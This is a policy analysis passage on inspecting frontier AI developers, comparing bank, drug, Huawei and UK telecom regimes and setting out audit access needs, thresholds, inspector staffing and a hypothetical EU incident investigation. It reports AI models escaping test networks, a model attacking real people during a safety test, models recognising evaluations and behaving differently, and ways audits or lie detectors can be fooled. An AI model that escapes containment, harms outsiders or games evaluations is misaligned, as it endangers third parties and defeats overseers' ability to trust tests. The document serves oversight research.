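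Ofcom's *Draft Revised General statement of policy under section 105Y* sets out the maximum penalties. Breaking a security duty can cost an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or up to £100,000 a day if the violation continues. Failing to provide information can cost up to £10 million, or up to £50,000 a day. Ofcom generally needs a company's consent to disclose information about it, but there are many exceptions. For example, when the NCSC requests information for its own work, Ofcom expects to provide it without first consulting the operator.

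So far, Ofcom has relied mostly on written questions. Ofcom (2026) reports that it supervised 38 large and medium-sized operators in the year to September 2025. It usually gives them six months to answer a set of questions. Three years after the new duties took effect, it had assessed 67 of the 258 measures in the government's code of practice. This is slower than necessary for a fast-moving threat, but operators have until 2028 to adopt some of the measures.

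In their answers, more than half of the largest operators seemed to find it uneconomic or impractical to test new equipment properly before agreeing to buy it, and around half were likely to miss deadlines for controlling who can access their systems. Ofcom didn't consider these problems serious enough for a formal investigation and used none of its enforcement powers under the Act that year, but it sent a warning letter to one operator whose answers were poor.

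Operators reported only nine cyber incidents during the year, while a Chinese hacking group was spying on telecom companies around the world, and Ofcom was unsure whether that count was accurate. It now plans to use more inspections and targeted tests to check what operators tell it. The Act's section on *Assessment notices* requires Ofcom to publish each year how many times inspectors have entered premises under these notices. On 17 August 2026 the government opened a call for evidence, closing on 12 October, on how well the Act is working, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government inquiry into Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 sections 1 to 13*.

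### Comparing the four systems

| Feature | US banks | US drug supply | Huawei centre | UK telecom operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Banking agencies | FDA | Security-cleared staff of a Huawei-owned centre | Ofcom or someone it appoints |
| Trigger | Regular cycle | FDA's assessment of risk | Yearly programme approved by the NCSC | Ofcom's decision to assess compliance |
| What they can see | All the bank's affairs | Plant, materials and production records | Source code and equipment | Tests, equipment, documents and willing staff |
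| Where | The bank's offices or remotely | Plants in the US and abroad | Banbury | Business premises |
| Cost of refusing | Fines, prosecution or loss of deposit insurance | Loss of the right to sell the plant's drugs | No legal penalty, but probably lost sales | Up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day |
| Secrecy | Findings stay secret | FDA publishes many findings without trade secrets | Details for operators and a public yearly report | Disclosure usually needs consent, with exceptions |
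| Review | Appeal within the agency, then court after a formal order | Court | None under a specific law | Appeal, usually before the operator has to comply |
| Main weakness | Supervisors acted too slowly | Too few inspections abroad | Nobody could make Huawei improve | Heavy reliance on written answers |

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Inspection works best when the government can withdraw a company's permission to operate, when inspectors have a settled standard to judge the company against, and when the thing they inspect doesn't change much. Inspection of AI falls short on all three conditions, to different degrees.

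A bank needs a charter and a drug maker needs approval for most new drugs, so both have a lot to lose if they turn inspectors away. AI developers generally need no licence. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market, which is a similar threat, but the US government has no general power of this kind. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would come closest to the FDA's refusal rule, because a developer that withheld its code or weights could not release its model.

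Border officials can stop a shipment of tablets much more easily than they can stop people using a model over the internet. A threat to withdraw permission works only if the regulator is willing to carry it out. Hospitals could not easily replace the Indian plant's cisplatin, and many businesses would have the same difficulty if a regulator suddenly banned the model they relied on.

The lack of a settled standard may be a bigger problem. An FDA inspector can compare a plant's records with detailed manufacturing rules. An AI inspector could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but would have more trouble judging whether those tests were good enough. For example, there is no agreed level at which a model's ability to help with a cyberattack becomes unacceptable. In the Royal Bank of Scotland case, investigators found bad conduct that the regulator's rules didn't cover.

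A written standard isn't enough by itself, however. Silicon Valley Bank looked sound on some of the official measures until shortly before it failed. AI regulators could miss problems in the same way if they judged a model only by a fixed list of tests.

AI systems also change faster than drug plants. A drug maker has to tell the FDA about important changes to its production process and often needs approval first, whereas an AI developer can change a model's instructions or filters overnight. The Huawei centre had a similar problem in 2019, when it had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station because Huawei supplied different software to Britain's four mobile operators.

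An AI inspector would have an easier job than the Huawei centre did in one respect. Model weights are a file, and inspectors could check that two copies are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file that change if anyone alters it. They could do this without rebuilding the model. But they would still need proof that the company's servers were running those weights for customers, with the same instructions and filters the inspectors had tested.

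## What inspection of frontier AI developers would need

The access an inspector needs depends on what the inspector wants to find out. Six questions about a frontier developer matter most for safety, and the table gives the least access an inspector would need to answer each one.

| Question | Least access that could settle it | Why less would not |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The model without refusals or filters, plus permission to retrain it if the danger is serious | A refusal can hide an ability |
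| Do the safeguards work? | The product as customers get it, the same model without safeguards, and a description of the filters | A failed attack may only mean that the attacker missed the weak spot |
| Is the tested model the one in use? | A check of the weights and settings on the company's servers | The company could send inspectors' questions to a different model |
| How does the company use its models internally? | Logs of what the models did, their permissions, accounts of computing use, and interviews with staff | Outsiders cannot see internal use |
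| Does the company report its incidents? | Original logs that inspectors can search themselves | An incident report covers only what the company noticed |
| Does the company guard its weights well? | Records of who can reach them and who did, plus a simulated attack | A written policy shows only what should happen |

Inspectors can answer only the questions about a model's abilities and safeguards by testing it. To answer the rest, they need to see records or inspect the company's computers. A law like Senator Warner's bill, which would give inspectors access only to the model, would leave most of the questions unanswered.

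Anthropic's experience shows why inspectors need original logs. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models might have reached the open internet, and disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

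Anthropic seems to have searched in good faith, but a regulator that relied on its July report would have missed one break-in. The company also used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Inspectors might want to check a sample of those transcripts by hand or with another company's model.

Developers' internal use of AI is harder to assess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research its models do, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders can't verify such figures without access to the company's logs and accounts. In October 2026, METR reported that deep access to OpenAI had revealed gaps in the company's oversight of its AI agents.

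Even deep access doesn't settle every question. METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Inspectors can judge how well a company guards its weights without having a copy of them. They could instead examine a list of the people who can access the weights and a log of who did, which would be much less valuable to a thief. But a security policy alone isn't enough. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes "reasonable" assurance, which requires a minimum level of access, from "limited" assurance, which is possible with less. An auditor with too little access may be able to judge what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

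### What research has found about access

Researchers have disagreed about how much access auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that they need more than a model's answers. Access to the weights and internal states lets auditors attack the model more effectively, study how it works and retrain it. They can also design better tests if they have documents and details of its training.

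Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, were more positive about black-box access because it shows how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But they call it a minimum and ask when auditors need more, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask, and how much computing power the auditor had. They trained small detection programs to do three kinds of audit. In the two that involved deception, they scored the programs on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

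One audit tested whether a developer was cheating by reporting the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, the score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of questions. It rose as the auditor saw more of the model's internal states. The models were tiny classifiers built for the experiment, so the exact scores may not apply to a chatbot. But the result supports the table's answer on whether the tested model is the one in use, since a dishonest company can choose answers that look normal.

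Another audit used a detector to look for lies told by four language models whose weights anyone can download. The detector scored 0.90 with 3,000 sample conversations and no internal states, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one layer of internal states, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Further layers added very little on most of the models. A company could provide one layer's internal states through a special API without handing over the weights, which would answer part of the security objection.

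However, the detectors performed much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An inspector therefore shouldn't treat passing a lie detector test as proof that a model is honest.

The third audit measured whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Extra questions and computing power helped much more here than internal access did. A regulator checking recruitment software for discrimination may therefore have little reason to demand its weights.

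These experiments didn't include access to training data or weights. For evidence on that kind of access, Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not.

Auditors also need time and background information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, partial access to internal states for a significant jump in ability, and full access, including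 retraining, when a release decision depends on the result.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Auditors could use these records to check whether managers had acted on a worrying test result, which they could not learn from testing the model.

The outside investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell well short of what inspection would need. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

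### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, the model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

The figure makes good results less convincing, because an outside tester can't easily tell whether the model is safe or only behaving well for the test. It doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. Asking more questions of the same kind won't solve this problem. More realistic tests may help, but if the model doesn't write down its suspicions, a tester with black-box access can't know whether the added realism worked.

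*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic looked for the same problem by examining Mythos 5.2's internal states during the company's own behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

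An inspector with access to a model's internal states could try to find out whether it behaves better when it detects a test. Researchers can sometimes weaken the signals inside a model that represent the possibility of being tested. The inspector could run a test normally, repeat it with those signals weakened, and compare the results. If the model behaved much worse the second time, its good behaviour in normal tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

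Bad behaviour in a test is useful evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation, so a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the result for that reason alone. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

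As models get better at recognising tests, inspectors should probably spend more of their effort on records of what the models have already done. Logs of ordinary use largely avoid that problem because nobody is testing the model at the time.

### Which models and companies to inspect

Unless the law requires developers to submit models for testing, they decide which ones officials can test before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

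Many proposals use the amount of computing power needed to train a model as the trigger, such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, and officials can check it against computing records.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, exposed a weakness in the FRONTIER Act's threshold on 4 December when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. In another LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN notes that this figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, may still have used more.

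If they did, the bill would still cover Anthropic as a company, because a single model above the threshold is enough. But the company's safety framework would only have to apply to models above the threshold, so it could leave out a very capable model that was cheaper to train.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this hard to correct. It requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years but allows only an increase. That makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But better training methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computing. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

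The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below it. This design is better, although it gives the Commission more discretion.

A threshold based on capability is closer to officials' concerns, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that some of the main dangers, such as loss of control over a model, have no accepted measure. One simple measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it, alongside other measurements, to set limits on development. But as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could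 therefore have quite different abilities.

A threshold based on company size is the easiest to check, since revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts. It doesn't become outdated when training methods improve, and it identifies companies that can afford an inspection. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous biology model.

An incident is also a good reason to inspect a company of any size, as long as the law defines incidents broadly enough. The Hugging Face attack did not trigger California's reporting duty, according to Goyal and colleagues. A sensible law might use company size to decide who gets regular inspections, use a model's capabilities to decide how deep they go, and allow an inspection after any serious incident, regardless of the company's size or the model's training.

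### Who should inspect

Government officials are the inspectors most independent of the company, because it doesn't pay them. They can also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. Khan points out that the US has only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

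But officials may lack the necessary skills. The whole AI Office had 140 staff before its new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe, while Pour Demain recommended 160 to supervise general-purpose models alone. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised senior research jobs at up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but frontier developers often pay several times as much. An agency that can't match those salaries will probably lose staff to the companies they inspect.

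Private verifiers can pay more, but they have a financial reason to please the developer. If a verifier had four equally valuable clients, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified do not adequately control catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it only works if someone else discovers the ones they miss.

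Inspectors who work at a company all year can follow changes to its models between annual visits. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Resident evaluators would understand the company better than occasional visitors, but they could also start to see problems the way its staff do. The bank examiners at Wells Fargo had permanent access and still failed to follow up hundreds of complaints. Moving inspectors between companies every year or two would help, though they would take some knowledge of each company's secrets with them.

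Control of the inspectors' report also matters. When METR studied AI research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions but not what they contained. An inspection law could solve much of this problem by requiring that the full report go to a regulator in confidence and letting the company redact only the public version.

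For the largest developers, the best choice is probably a small permanent team of officials who can hire specialists for particular tests. Private verifiers make more sense for routine checks, provided that officials repeat some of their work.

### The case against strong powers

Inspection costs both the agency and developers money. Developers need staff to set up secure access and answer questions, and some of these people would otherwise be working on safety. The burden is greater for new companies. Khan describes the audits and pre-release tests in a plan published by OpenAI as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer.

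Inspection can also cause delays, and official tests can cause the kind of harm they are supposed to prevent. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests while it improved its security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its work only around the start of October. If developers had needed the results before release, a problem at one agency could have held up several companies for weeks.

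OpenAI's plan deals with delay by letting a developer release its model if the government doesn't finish testing by a deadline. Khan points out that the test then matters only if the agency has enough staff to keep up. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block a model that fails. That would make testing more effective, but a slow agency would do more damage.

Governments could use inspections to punish companies they dislike, as Media Matters accused the FTC of doing. A fixed schedule makes this harder, but inspections after an incident can't be scheduled in advance, so companies need a quick way to challenge them in court.

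The most serious objection may be that inspection makes people too confident. Customers could take an official test as proof of safety, and a developer might do less of its own testing. The risk is greater because lie detectors can fail on new kinds of lies, and models can detect signs that they are being tested. An inspection report should therefore state prominently what the inspectors could not see.

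These are good reasons to be careful about letting an agency block releases, but weaker reasons to keep inspectors away from existing logs, because inspectors can read those without delaying a launch.

### An inspection after an incident, day by day

Suppose a developer sells a model in the EU and also uses it to test network defences. One Monday, its security team discovers that the model left the test network and copied files from a Dutch port operator. If everything went quickly, the AI Office might investigate as follows.

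On day 1, the developer has to start preparing the incident report that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. The code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and this developer reports on day 2.

The AI Office first wants to make sure that nobody deletes anything. It has no express power to order this, but it can send an Article 91 request the same day, naming the logs it wants. If the company then deleted them, its answer would be incomplete and it could be fined. The office can ask the company to keep a copy of the exact weights and settings, but it can't require this.

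On day 4, officials want to speak to the engineer who saw the first alert. The engineer can decline, so the officials put their questions to the company under Article 91 instead.

The company answers on day 7 that there was only one break-in. Officials know that Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, so they send another Article 91 request for every transcript from the same test environment. The company objects that the request is too broad. The office replies that it needs the transcripts to check whether the company assessed the model's risks properly, and it receives them on day 10. By day 12 its staff have found a second break-in.

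The office now wants to test the model under Article 92, so it consults the AI Board and drafts a formal decision. In the decision, the office asks for the version involved in the break-ins, access to its internal states, and a fast connection. It also appoints two outside experts.

It is optimistic to assume that the Commission adopts the decision on day 20, because ENISA and Anthropic spent a whole summer discussing access to Mythos. The company normally has to comply even if it challenges the decision in court. An isolated machine at the company's premises might be the safest place for the tests, but the office needs permission to enter, so the office may have to connect remotely.

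From day 22 to day 30, the experts recreate the break-in on a closed network. They run the original test, then tell the model that the port is real, and then weaken its internal signals of suspicion. The model attacks each time. This casts doubt on the company's explanation that the model believed it was in a simulation.

On day 31, the office uses its Article 92 access to the company's servers to compare the tested weights with those customers use, and finds that they match. It can then use the evaluation as evidence to request, under Article 93, that the company limit the model's access to outside networks. If the danger had been urgent, the Commission could have considered interim measures as early as day 12.

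A fine would take longer. Even if the Commission sent its preliminary findings on day 31, the company would have until at least day 52 to reply.

American officials could do much less. The FTC might get the logs but probably couldn't run the tests. Officials could send in a private verifier only if the FRONTIER Act became law and covered the developer.
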